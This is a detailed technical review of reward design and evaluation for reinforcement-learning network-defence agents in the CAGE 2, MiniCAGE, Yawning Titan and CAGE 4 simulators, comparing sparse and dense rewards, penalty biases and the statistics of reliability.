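The penalty for restoring a machine represents the interruption to its users. It is the same for one employee's computer as for the operational server, although the interruptions would differ greatly. One restore carries the same penalty as leaving an enterprise server compromised for one step, or a user machine for ten. One disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as ten restores.

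Restoring a user machine therefore directly increases the total reward only if the attacker would otherwise have held it for more than ten steps. Discounting raises that threshold. With γ = 0.9, the defender loses only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 point even if a user machine stays compromised forever, so restoring it never avoids a larger penalty than it incurs. Restoring it can still increase the reward indirectly by keeping the attacker away from the servers.

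Adding a deceptive machine in Yawning Titan carries the same penalty as eight restores, while placing a decoy in CAGE 2 carries none. The CAGE 2 decoy is a fake service on an existing machine, which is simpler to provide than a whole extra machine, but the difference in penalties is still large enough to teach agents opposite habits.

The published penalties also differ from those that agents received. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, which gave the defender less reason to prevent the others. The defender's observations also sometimes failed to show that the attacker had exploited a machine. They released a corrected version and a much faster rewrite, MiniCAGE. They ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE, and the scores agreed almost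 perfectly.

### Four biases in the CAGE 2 reward

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues list four ways the CAGE 2 penalties could mislead an agent. They derived these from the network's structure and did not test them by changing one penalty at a time.

All user machines carry the same penalty, although some are easier to attack than others. The same is true of the enterprise servers. If two user machines are compromised, clearing either one saves the same 0.1 points per step. This encourages the agent to treat them as interchangeable, and it can learn which matters more only from what the attacker does later.

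The penalty for a compromised operational server is no larger than for a compromised enterprise server, even though an attacker on the operational server is much closer to causing the disruption that carries a 10-point penalty. An agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing by clearing the operational server first. A far-sighted agent would learn to do so, provided it has experienced enough disruptions to connect the later penalty to the compromised server.

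The penalty for a compromised ordinary operational machine is 0.1 points per step, the same as for a user machine, although the operational machine is closer to the operational server. The penalty for restoring a machine is ten times as large, which favours leaving an intruder there alone. As long as the attackers used in training do not go through these machines, the weakness harms the agent little, and testing against the same attackers may not reveal it. Bates and colleagues warn that the reward would not generalise well to an attacker that took this route.

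The penalty for a restore favours restoring servers and neglecting user machines. Restoring an enterprise server offsets the penalty after one step, but restoring a user machine takes ten. Yet the attacker needs user machines to get any further, so the immediate penalties discourage restores that could prevent larger penalties later. This is the only bias for which Bates and colleagues offer evidence from trained agents. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the default reward made about 86 restores per 100-step episode, 57 of them on enterprise machines and 16 on user machines.

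The 2026 agents' preference for restoring enterprise machines fits the predicted bias, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the preference could come partly from poor training. The reward deducts 1 point per restore, which should discourage restoring, yet the agents restored machines 86 times per episode and lost 86 points from this alone. Agents in a 2023 study lost only about 16 points in total against the same attacker, B-line, in a slightly different version of the simulator. Much better policies for this reward therefore probably existed, and the 2026 agents may have ended training before finding them.

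It is also unclear which of the penalties count as shaping. If a compromised machine is harmful in itself, for example because the attacker can read its data, the penalties belong to the true reward and the designer only has to get the amounts right. If only the operational server matters, the other penalties are shaping, and they are not potential-based because the agent receives them again on every step. A potential-based version would subtract reward when a machine is compromised and add it back when the machine recovers, apart from a small correction for discounting. The theorem still applies when the defender sees only part of the network, and the simulator can calculate the potential from its own complete record during training, although Bates and colleagues call it an open question whether such a potential is possible in that case. Finding a potential that helps the agent learn is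 harder.

### The reshaping study of 2023

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, tested whether different reward values would train better defenders in CAGE 2. They started from the competition's winning agent, which uses PPO with a fixed rule that picks the most effective available decoy for each machine, and changed only the reward. They trained 15 agents from scratch for 75,000 episodes for each reward and each of the two attackers. They then tested the trained agents over 1,000 episodes and scored all of them with the original penalties.

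They rescaled the penalties in three ways. One version divided all penalties by ten, and another multiplied them all by ten. The third left −0.1 unchanged but turned −1 into −10 and −10 into −100. In two further versions, the agent received either 0.1 or 1 point on every step that would otherwise have earned 0. They also tested a *curiosity bonus*, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that its predictive model failed to predict.

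| Reward used in training | Average score against B-line | Average score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the larger penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| 0.1 points for steps without a penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| 1 point for steps without a penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |
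| Original penalties plus curiosity bonus | −18.1 | −19.0 |

These scores are for episodes of 100 steps. Against B-line, none of the three rescalings significantly changed the final score. Agents trained on the two versions with larger penalties learned faster over roughly the first 10,000 episodes, and those trained on the version with smaller penalties learned more slowly.

Two of the rescalings failed badly against Meander. Dividing every penalty by ten cannot change which policy is best, so the problem must be in the learning process. Bates and colleagues suggest that the reward signal had become too weak for efficient learning. The unchanged training settings may also have contributed, because PPO as they used it includes a small fixed incentive to keep the agent's choices random, which weighs more heavily when the penalties are smaller.

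When only the larger penalties grew, the best policy may also have changed. If the penalty for a restore rose from 1 to 10 along with the other penalties of that size, it equalled the combined penalty for leaving a user machine compromised for all 100 steps of the episode. Restoring a user machine could not then have directly reduced the total penalty.

As episode length increased from 50 to 100 steps, agents from the two failed versions lost about 0.5 points per additional step, compared with 0.16 for agents trained on the original penalties. A loss of 0.5 points per step equals the penalty for five compromised machines at 0.1 each. The failed agents may have learned to protect the servers while leaving the low-penalty machines to the attacker, which would fit Meander's thorough exploration of the user machines. But frequent restores could produce the same loss, and Bates and colleagues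 did not report which actions the agents took.

Giving agents a full point for each penalty-free step changed their incentives considerably. Restoring the only compromised user machine could now offset its own penalty almost immediately instead of after ten steps. But scores barely changed, and none of the small improvements against B-line were statistically significant. Bates and colleagues had also considered that agents might exploit these rewards by avoiding scans of machines that might be compromised, but they found no sign of this.

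The curiosity bonus lowered the average scores and raised their standard deviation, from 5.5 to 10.0 against B-line and from 4.3 to 7.8 against Meander. Myles Foley and colleagues had earlier found that curiosity greatly helped defenders against B-line, though not against Meander. Bates and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule for choosing decoys left less to explore, and that some of the earlier gains may have come from strategies that exploited bugs in the simulator.

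### Why the results were inconclusive

A bug fix changed the agents' scores more than most of the new rewards did. In August 2022, after the competition, its organisers corrected two errors in the simulator. One had made an attack on two of the user machines fail, and the other had made the defender's first observation show every machine as already scanned by the attacker. The winning agent scored −13.8 against B-line in the competition and −16.0 when retrained in the corrected simulator. Bates and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining it in the old version, where it matched the original result. Against B-line, this 2.2-point shift was larger than the effect of any reward they tested, including the curiosity bonus. The faults that Emerson and colleagues described in 2024 were probably still present, so some penalties may have been missing during both training and testing.

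The comparison was also biased towards the original reward, because Bates and colleagues used the learning rate and other settings that the winning agent's developers had chosen for the original penalties. A tenfold change in the penalties might work well with different settings. When Booth and colleagues tested several rewards in Hungry Thirsty, the ranking of the rewards changed with the learning rate.

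The statistics also cannot establish that the rewards were equally good, because a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a small one. The study gives a single standard deviation for each score, which does not separate variation between episodes from variation between the 15 training runs. Readers cannot tell whether a reward made training more reliable or only made the agents' results vary less from one episode to the next. The same rescaling was harmless against one attacker and disastrous against the other, so the results do not support a general rule about the size of penalties.

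The largest problem is that Bates and colleagues, who needed a common score for agents trained on different rewards, used the original CAGE 2 reward, with all its biases. Suppose one agent restores five extra user machines in an episode, each of which would otherwise have stayed compromised for eight steps. It prevents 40 machine-steps of compromise and so avoids 4 points of penalty, but it incurs 5 points for the restores, so its score falls by 1. The study therefore can't show which training reward produces the best defender, only which one produces the best CAGE 2 score.

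In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues call their 2023 results inconclusive and note that the study judged agents only by total reward per episode. Their new experiments in MiniCAGE show that the choice of metric can change the ranking. Agents trained on the default reward narrowly had the best average score by that reward, but agents trained on a simpler, sparse reward allowed fewer machines to be compromised.

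## Sparse against dense rewards in network defence

In 2023 Bates and colleagues scored every agent by the original CAGE 2 reward, and their results were inconclusive. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) counted compromised machines instead. In Yawning Titan, agents trained with either of two simple sparse rewards did much better on this measure than agents trained with dense rewards. In MiniCAGE, the faster version of CAGE 2, their advantage was small and their worst episodes were worse.

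The work extends *Less is more?*, in which Bates and colleagues compared three rewards under two orders of play. Many results in the two papers match to the last digit, so the papers evidently share training runs, and the second is not an independent replication of the first.

### The experiment

Most of the experiments used the simulator Yawning Titan. The machines form a chain, and the attacker always enters at the same one. Every machine is as vulnerable as the simulator allows, so an attack never fails. On each turn, the attacker attacks with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine. In an extended version, it can also place a decoy, which can stop an attack before it succeeds.

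| Reward | Points at the end of each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every machine |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 for each machine the attacker holds |
| Complex dense | As simple dense, and −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing |

The complex dense reward is a simplified version of the rewards in popular simulators. Its penalty for a decoy is a guess based on the idea that restoring a whole machine disrupts users more than briefly disturbing one service.

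Bates and colleagues used networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines and tested three move orders within each step. The attacker moves first in one, as is usual in simulators, and the defender moves first in another. The third, which they call random, starts with one of these orders at random and then alternates between them, so every other step the attacker gets two moves in a row before the defender can respond.

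The researchers trained 25 agents with PPO for every combination of reward, network size and order. Each agent trained for between 0.5 and 2.5 million steps, depending on network size. They tested each agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They repeated the comparison with DQN, and with both algorithms in MiniCAGE. The published results took 720 processor days. The researchers mostly kept the default training settings of a standard software library and did not search for the best settings for each reward.

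### Counting compromises within a step

Suppose an attacker holds two machines in a three-machine network. During one step, it takes the third, and the defender then restores one. The attacker ends the step with two machines, just as it would if it had done nothing and the defender had only scanned. A reward calculated from the network's state at the end of the step is the same in both cases, although the attacker briefly held the whole network in the first.

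The *ground truth score* avoids this by also counting the compromised machines between the two moves. If m_intra is that number and m_end the number at the end of the step, the score for the step is

Score = max(m_intra, m_end)

In the example, this gives max(3, 2) = 3 when the attacker takes the third machine and 2 when it does nothing. Lower scores are better, and the results below are averages per step.

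The difference matters even for a perfect defender. When the attacker moves first, it takes the entry machine on 90 per cent of steps, and the defender can do no better than restore that machine at once. Every step then ends with a clean network, so the sparse positive reward gives the full 100 points per episode, but the ground truth score is 0.9 because the attacker held the machine for part of each step on which it got in. If the defender moves first and has decoys, it can keep the attacker out, and the best possible ground truth score is 0.

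Bates and colleagues described the 2025 version of the score as a penalty of 1 for any step in which the attacker held a machine. But they reported averages as low as −26 per step, so that version evidently also counted how many machines the attacker held.

The score weights every machine equally and does not penalise restores. Apart from what happens within a step, it is the simple dense reward with the sign reversed, so one might expect agents trained on that reward to do best.

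### Measures of risk and variation

The measures of risk and reliability come from Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. An average can hide rare disasters, so they use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a result X and a fraction α, it is

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the level that separates the worst fraction α of results from the rest. With 1,000 test episodes and α = 0.05, CVaR is the average over the worst 50. This formula assumes that low results are bad. For a count of compromised machines high results are bad, so the relevant figure is the average of the highest 5 per cent.

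Two further measures describe training, and both use the *interquartile range* (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because training results often cluster at two levels, near the starting and final performance.

*Dispersion across time* (DT) measures how unsteadily a single run improves. It is the interquartile range of the changes in score from one evaluation to the next, within a sliding window. A run that scores 10, 12, 14 and 16 gains 2 each time, so its dispersion is zero. A run that scores 10, 16, 9 and 17 changes by 6, −7 and 8, so its dispersion is large, even though it ends slightly higher. *Dispersion across runs* (DR) is the interquartile range of separate runs' performance at the same point in training.

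Chan and colleagues also measured the worst sudden drops in performance during training and the largest falls from an earlier peak, which Bates and colleagues did not report. In tests on simulated movement tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable during training on every measure. Both were relatively unreliable after training. Good average performance therefore does not show that an algorithm is reliable, and an algorithm that is reliable in one respect may not be in another.

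Different rewards produce returns on different scales, which makes their dispersions hard to compare. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing by the range of performance, from the start of training to the 95th percentile. Bates and colleagues chose a different correction for dispersion across runs. They take each run's average return Rᵢ over the last 20 per cent of training and calculate

R′ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

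DR′ is the interquartile range of these values. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 25 runs, as the notation suggests, dividing by σ removes most of what DR′ was meant to measure. If all the differences between runs were ten times as large, σ would be too, and DR′ would stay the same. For normally distributed returns, DR′ is about 1.35 whether the runs differ by one point or by a thousand.

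DR′ can even improve when a run fails. Suppose that twelve runs end with a return of 99, twelve with 101 and one with 100. The interquartile range is 2 and the standard deviation 0.98, so DR′ is 2.04. If the run at 100 instead collapses to 0, the interquartile range is still 2, but the standard deviation rises to 19.6 and DR′ falls to 0.10. When all runs end with the same return, which is the most reliable case, the formula divides zero by zero. DR′ therefore describes the shape of the distribution, in particular how tightly the middle half of the runs cluster compared with the outliers, and is a poor measure of how far apart the runs are.

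The scale of the returns may also distort dispersion across time, since Bates and colleagues describe no correction for it. In Yawning Titan, this dispersion was about 20 to 30 times as high for the dense rewards as for the sparse ones. Part of that gap is probably due to scale, because with 50 machines the simple dense return can vary by more than 3,000 points per episode and the sparse positive return by only 100. In MiniCAGE, where the returns were closer in size, dispersion across time was only about 1.6 times as high for the default reward as for the sparse positive one.

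### Results in Yawning Titan

With decoys available, PPO agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward let the attacker hold an average of 2.00 machines across all network sizes and orders. The average was 2.69 for the sparse positive reward, 6.21 for complex dense, 6.29 for simple dense and 10.29 for sparse negative. The ranking was the same for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, from 2.16 for sparse positive-negative to 10.90 for sparse negative. The gaps between rewards were small in networks of 2 machines and grew with network size.

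The table gives the average scores for 50 machines. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 25 runs reached the best possible score, which the researchers did not calculate for the alternating order.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 (25) | 1.36 (23) | 26.98 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 (25) | 0.81 (24) | 18.04 |
| Complex dense | 10.05 (0) | 6.71 (0) | 31.44 |
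| Simple dense | 12.53 (0) | 8.42 (0) | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 (0) | 24.33 (0) | 33.10 |

When the attacker moved first, as is usual, every run with either of the two best sparse rewards was optimal, and no run with a dense reward was. This is much clearer evidence of reliable training than DR′. In the averaged results, DR′ was 0.12 for both the sparse positive and simple dense rewards, and 0.19 for the sparse positive-negative reward.

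Bates and colleagues consider the alternating order the most realistic, and most agents failed in it. An attacker that gains 0.9 machines per step compromises a chain of 50 machines in about 56 steps, so a network with no defence would average about 36 compromised machines over an episode. Agents trained with dense rewards did only slightly better. The sparse positive average of 26.98 was also poor, but its best run scored 0.94, while no dense run scored below 27. If the failed runs scored about 32, as they did with the dense rewards, then roughly 4 of the 25 sparse positive runs and 11 of the 25 sparse positive-negative runs succeeded. This setting is one of fifteen, but it accounts for about two thirds of the sparse positive reward's overall average of 2.69.

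The sparse positive reward did worse than the dense ones when the defender moved first and had no decoys. With 50 machines, an average of 12.68 were compromised under sparse positive, against 8.30 under simple dense, and sparse positive also did worse with 10 and 20 machines. Bates and colleagues explained in 2025 that, without decoys, the defender cannot stop the attacker from taking a machine at the end of the step, so it earns the reward only on the 10 per cent of steps when the attacker does nothing. Adding the penalty for losing the whole network helped greatly. With 10 machines, all 25 sparse positive-negative runs were optimal in this setting, compared with 10 of the sparse positive runs.

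The overall ranking was the same with DQN, which handled the alternating order much better. In that order, agents trained with the two best sparse rewards averaged 1.23 and 1.42 compromised machines across all network sizes, compared with 8.24 and 9.30 for the dense rewards. When the defender moved first, however, simple dense agents averaged 0.77, fewer than the 1.25 for sparse positive-negative and 2.12 for sparse positive. This is an exception to the claim by Bates and colleagues that the best DQN agents, like the best PPO agents, always came from one of these two sparse rewards.

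The published PPO average for the complex dense reward is 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which is impossible. To match the reported overall average of 6.21, the figure would have to be about 1.65, which is close to the 1.28 for the simple dense reward.

### Why the dense rewards did worse

Bates and colleagues warn that dense rewards can bias agents towards inferior policies. Such a bias fits the results in CAGE 2, but not those for the simple dense reward in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moves first, restoring the entry machine at once leaves no machine compromised at the end of any step. This earns the highest possible return under both the simple dense and sparse positive rewards. Under the complex dense reward, restoring a machine subtracts 0.5 points but leaving it compromised subtracts 1, so clearing each intrusion immediately should still give the higher return.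 The dense rewards therefore favoured much the same behaviour as the sparse ones, but the agents trained on them failed to learn it.

The rewards that did badly contain only penalties, which may be why they did badly. Bates and colleagues tested this in two ways on a network of 10 machines. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that agents received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also made the simple dense reward positive by giving 1 point for each machine that the attacker did not hold. Both changes shift the reward by a constant at each step, and every episode lasts 100 steps, so neither changes which policy is best.

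The shifted sparse reward still gave 25 optimal runs out of 25 when the attacker moved first. When the defender moved first and there were no decoys, it gave 20 optimal runs, compared with 10 for the original sparse positive reward. Making the dense reward positive changed little. With the attacker moving first and decoys available, the positive dense reward left an average of 1.64 machines compromised, compared with 1.82 for the original dense reward and 0.90 for the sparse rewards.

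The researchers tried more constants in a second experiment. Agents received 1 − c when the computer network was clean and −c otherwise, with c set to −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5. At first the choice of c strongly affected the results, and the researchers traced this to the training software. PPO uses one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the return, and the standard version sets a single limit on the combined size of their updates. A constant makes the returns larger, so early errors in estimating them are larger too. These errors then use up most of the permitted update, and the policy hardly changes.

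Earlier work had found similar effects in other algorithms. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that Q-learning performed significantly differently on versions of a task whose rewards differed only by a constant, and that centring the rewards made the algorithm more robust. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats adding a positive constant to the reward as equivalent to lowering the starting value estimates.

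Most of the differences disappeared after Bates and colleagues gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks and separate limits, and adjusted some other settings. Without decoys, all 25 runs were optimal for every constant when the attacker moved first, and at least 24 were when the defender moved first. Results with decoys varied more, especially in the alternating order, where the averages ranged from 2.02 to 4.98. The sign of the reward is therefore not the main reason for the sparse rewards' success. The original version, with c = 0, still has an advantage in standard PPO because the worst state, in which the network stays compromised, has a value of zero, close to the initial value estimate. With c = 1.5 and γ = 0.92, the value of that state is −1.5/(1 − 0.92) = −18.75.

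The *size* of the dense rewards could have caused the trouble in these experiments. Constants of at most 1.5 points per step were enough to disrupt standard PPO. With 50 machines, the simple dense reward can reach −50 per step, so the same problem could be far worse. It would also grow with the network, as the gap between the rewards did. Neither experiment tried dividing the dense reward by the number of machines, which would test this directly without changing the best policy.

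The repair also improved the results for the sparse positive reward. With the defender acting first and no decoys, 10 of 25 runs were optimal under standard PPO and all 25 were under the modified version, which means the reward had already been frequent enough. Bates and colleagues did not retrain the dense agents with the modified algorithm, so it is unclear how much those agents would have improved.

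Dense rewards usually did worse with DQN too, even though it has no separate policy network that large rewards could deprive of updates. This is some evidence that reward size is not the whole explanation. But large rewards can also disturb DQN. Bates and colleagues noted in 2023 that the original DQN's designers limited the size of rewards, which also limits the size of the corrections during training. Smaller rewards are not always better, since dividing the CAGE 2 penalties by ten in 2023 made training much worse against one of the two attackers.

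### Why the sparse negative reward failed

The sparse negative reward did worst overall in both simulators. Bates and colleagues explain that once the defender has learned to prevent a total loss, it no longer receives the penalty and so has no signal to guide further improvement.

The sparse negative reward is also too easy to maximise. In the largest network, a defender that keeps just one of 50 machines clean gets a perfect return, because the attacker needs at least 50 successful attacks to trigger the penalty. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, the sparse negative agents earned an average return of 0.0 while the attacker held an average of 9.31 machines. Better training could not have fixed this, because 0.0 is the highest possible return.

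### Behaviour in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues compared the three sparse rewards with the simulator's default reward. The table shows the results for PPO against B-line, the attacker that heads almost directly for the operational server. The figures from the third row down are counts per 100-step episode.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
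| Average compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Average in the worst 5 per cent | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
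| Restores | 66 | 75 | 29 | 86 |
| Restores of user machines | 63 | 63 | 7 | 16 |

The sparse positive agents kept the attacker at the edge of the network. They repeatedly restored user machines, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of the attacker's privileged access. The default agents mostly restored enterprise machines, where the attacker regained privileged access about 22 times per episode. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse agents' behaviour better aligned with security, because user machines have the fewest privileges and matter least to the factory's operations.

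The difference in the average is small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 1.24 to 1.34 for sparse positive and 1.31 to 1.51 for the default, so they overlap slightly, and the interval for sparse positive-negative overlaps far more. However, the attacker starts on a machine from which the defender cannot fully remove it, so no defender can bring the average much below 1. Counting only the compromises above 1, agents trained with the sparse positive reward allowed almost 30 per cent fewer than the default agents.

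The sparse positive agents did worse, however, on rare but serious outcomes. In the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, they allowed 3.11 compromised machines, against 2.02 for the default agents. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 28 times in 100 episodes, against 3 for the default agents. DQN agents showed the same pattern: those trained on sparse positive rewards had fewer compromised machines on average than the default agents (1.48 against 1.57), but more in the worst outcomes (2.97 against 2.32). In a summary for general readers on the conference website, Bates and colleagues describe the agents trained on simple sparse rewards as consistently lower-risk. That is true of most of the Yawning Titan results, but not of the worst episodes in MiniCAGE.

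Which agent is better depends on how much harm a disruption does. Over 100 steps, the sparse positive agents had 12 fewer machine-steps of compromise than the default agents but 0.25 more disruptions. Ignoring restores, they are better only if one disruption does less harm than 48 machine-steps of compromise. For the sparse positive-negative agents, the threshold is about 2.4 machine-steps, so almost anyone who cares about the server would prefer the default agents. The ground truth score does not show which agent is better, because it gives the operational server the same weight as every other machine.

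The default reward gives the server much more weight. By that reward, the sparse positive agents had a worse average than the default agents (−1.37 per step against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the poor average to the greater chance of a disruption, but that can be only part of the reason. At 10 points each, 0.28 disruptions per episode subtract 2.8 points, while the gap between the sparse positive agents' average and median is about 40 points per episode. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might remove the problem, or that the best policy under the default reward might sacrifice enterprise machines to keep the attacker busy near its target, which they regard as untenable in a real network.

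The default agents were also a weak baseline. Measured by their own reward, they did far worse than the 2023 agents, which used settings tuned for that reward and, at 100 steps per episode, trained three times as long. The MiniCAGE experiment therefore compares the rewards under modest training and untuned settings.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. DR′ was higher for the sparse positive reward than for the default (0.46 against 0.31), which contradicts the website's claim that sparse training is far more reproducible. But DR′ is weak evidence either way, given what it measures. The confidence intervals may be more informative. If they reflect differences between runs, the sparse positive runs varied about half as much as the default ones, and the sparse positive-negative runs slightly more.

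Bates and colleagues were surprised that the sparse agents restored machines less often than the default ones, even though only the default reward penalises restoring. But the sparse agents still made 66 restores in 100 steps, which is a great deal of interruption, and the finding does not hold in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first there, both successful kinds of sparse agent restored a machine on all 100 steps, including the ten or so on which the attacker had done nothing. The complex dense agents, which lost half a point for each restore, made 81. Designers therefore cannot assume that a sparse reward will limit interruptions.

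### When a sparse reward arrives often enough

Sparse rewards usually make learning slow because an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal. Bates and colleagues point out that network defence is different, because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent begins at the goal and has to stay there. In Yawning Titan, a defender that acts at random earns the sparse positive reward on the first step of at least one episode in ten, because the attacker does nothing on that step. The reward is sparse in the sense that it depends on very few of the network's possible states, but a good defender can receive it on every step.

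Evidence from robotics also suggests that frequency is what matters. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to reach a target, with 30 runs for each reward. The dense reward penalised distance from the target and gave a bonus for being inside it. The sparse reward was −1 per step until the arm reached the target and almost stopped moving. Agents learned faster and more steadily with the dense reward, but those trained with the sparse reward reached the target about three times as fast in the easier version of the task and twice as fast in the harder one. In the harder version, they also scored better on the dense reward. Part of this advantage may come from the requirement to stop, which the dense reward did not include.

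Vasan and colleagues also found a way to predict whether sparse training would work. They let an untrained policy act for 20,000 steps and counted how often it hit the target. More hits were associated with better learning, and they judged ten to be enough. The hit count depends partly on how long each attempt may last before the program resets the arm, so a designer can adjust that limit to get more hits. Using this rule, they trained four real robots from camera images in two to three hours each. The check takes at most about 35 minutes on a real robot and far less in a simulator.

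The same check could show where the sparse positive reward would fail in network defence. If episodes began with an intruder already deep in the network, or if a minor machine were nearly always infected, an untrained defender might never see a clean network. The designer also has to know when the network is clean. A simulator records every intrusion, but the defenders of a real network may not know about them all. Bates and colleagues therefore propose the ground truth score only for training and evaluation, and they leave open how far the approach scales to real networks.

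### The four recommendations

Bates and colleagues recommend that designers of network-defence agents use sparse, goal-based rewards by default, but avoid rewards that depend only on a bad outcome, such as the sparse negative reward. They add that adding a constant to the reward can still affect training, and that the plain sparse positive reward seems to work best across different algorithms. The Yawning Titan results support this advice for PPO and DQN with ordinary settings. For a network with one vital machine, the MiniCAGE results suggest that a designer should at least compare the disruptions of an agent trained on sparse rewards with those of an agent whose reward depends explicitly on that machine.

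They also recommend evaluating agents with a ground truth score as well as the return. This helps whichever reward is better, because the return can miss every intrusion that the defender reverses within the same step. However, a single count of machines also misses some things, and the separate counts of disruptions and restores revealed the most about the MiniCAGE agents.

The third recommendation is to randomise who moves first. Real attackers do not wait their turn, and agents that did perfectly in a fixed order often failed when the order alternated. An agent could still learn an alternating order because it is a regular pattern, so choosing the order at random at every step would be a harder test.

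Finally, they ask researchers to report CVaR and dispersion over time and across runs. For comparing rewards, Chan and colleagues' range-based correction would be safer than dividing by the standard deviation. When the best possible score is known, the number of runs that reach it is easier to interpret than either corrected measure.

Bates and colleagues state that they do not claim sparse rewards are always better than dense ones. In other safety-critical tasks, episodes may not begin at the goal. Their two dense rewards for Yawning Titan are also only a small sample of what designers could try, and neither is potential-based. A designer could add potential-based shaping to the sparse positive reward, with a potential equal to minus the number of compromised machines and set to zero at the end of each episode. This would leave the best policy unchanged while giving the agent feedback before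 the network is completely clean.

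## What a benchmark score and a single training run can show

Many papers train only three or five agents per method, far fewer than the 25 that Bates and colleagues used in 2026, and benchmark rankings often use only one agent per method. Scores vary between training runs even when the reward stays the same, so researchers need to know how large that variation is before comparing rewards.

### Identical settings, different results

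In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to make a simulated two-legged robot run, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two curves looked like those of different algorithms, and the difference between them was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). This was one of 126 possible splits, so the experiment shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference, but not how often they do.

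The same study also found that three published implementations of the TRPO algorithm averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running task with the same network size. Rescaling the rewards had a large effect on another algorithm, DDPG, and the effect differed between tasks. At some small scales the agents failed to learn, much as they did in the 2023 CAGE 2 study.

According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

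Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how using only a few training runs affects published comparisons. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, and drew small groups of runs at random to see what a study with only a few runs would have reported. The usual summary, the median score over the games, varied so much that one published ranking of two algorithms may have been the wrong way round. A reliable median required 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought were enough.

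Few groups can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval with every score and replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs because extreme scores barely affect it. This is also a drawback for safety, since a run that fails badly can drop out of the average. They also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, which keeps such runs visible.

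### Practice in 2026

This advice has since entered textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which states that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". In practice, the number of seeds varies. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares methods over 50 training seeds each, while *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) describes experiments with few seeds as still common.

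In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a few extra runs greatly narrowed the 95 per cent confidence intervals. They extended about 90 per cent of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With three seeds, the intervals for different methods overlapped through most of training, so the results did not establish a ranking. A narrow interval can also mislead, because the first few runs may happen to agree even when later runs would have differed widely.

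*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards, with three training runs for each. Under one of them, the main measure of the trained models' behaviour ranged from −0.070 to +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the rewards, so someone who trained only one model per reward could have found either reward to be better.

### An unlisted charge in CAGE Challenge 4

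A score can also measure something other than what its readers assume. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited CAGE 4, a successor to CAGE 2 that researchers use to compare learned defenders. Five defending agents protect different parts of a network on which simulated employees work, and the number of machines changes from episode to episode. The official score is the average total reward over 100 episodes of 500 steps against a standard attacker.

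TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official documentation from a defence research partnership of five countries, lists three kinds of event that lose the defenders points: an employee cannot work, an employee cannot reach a service, or either the attacker disrupts a machine or an employee uses a compromised service. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but some rise to 10 in the part of the network critical to the current mission.

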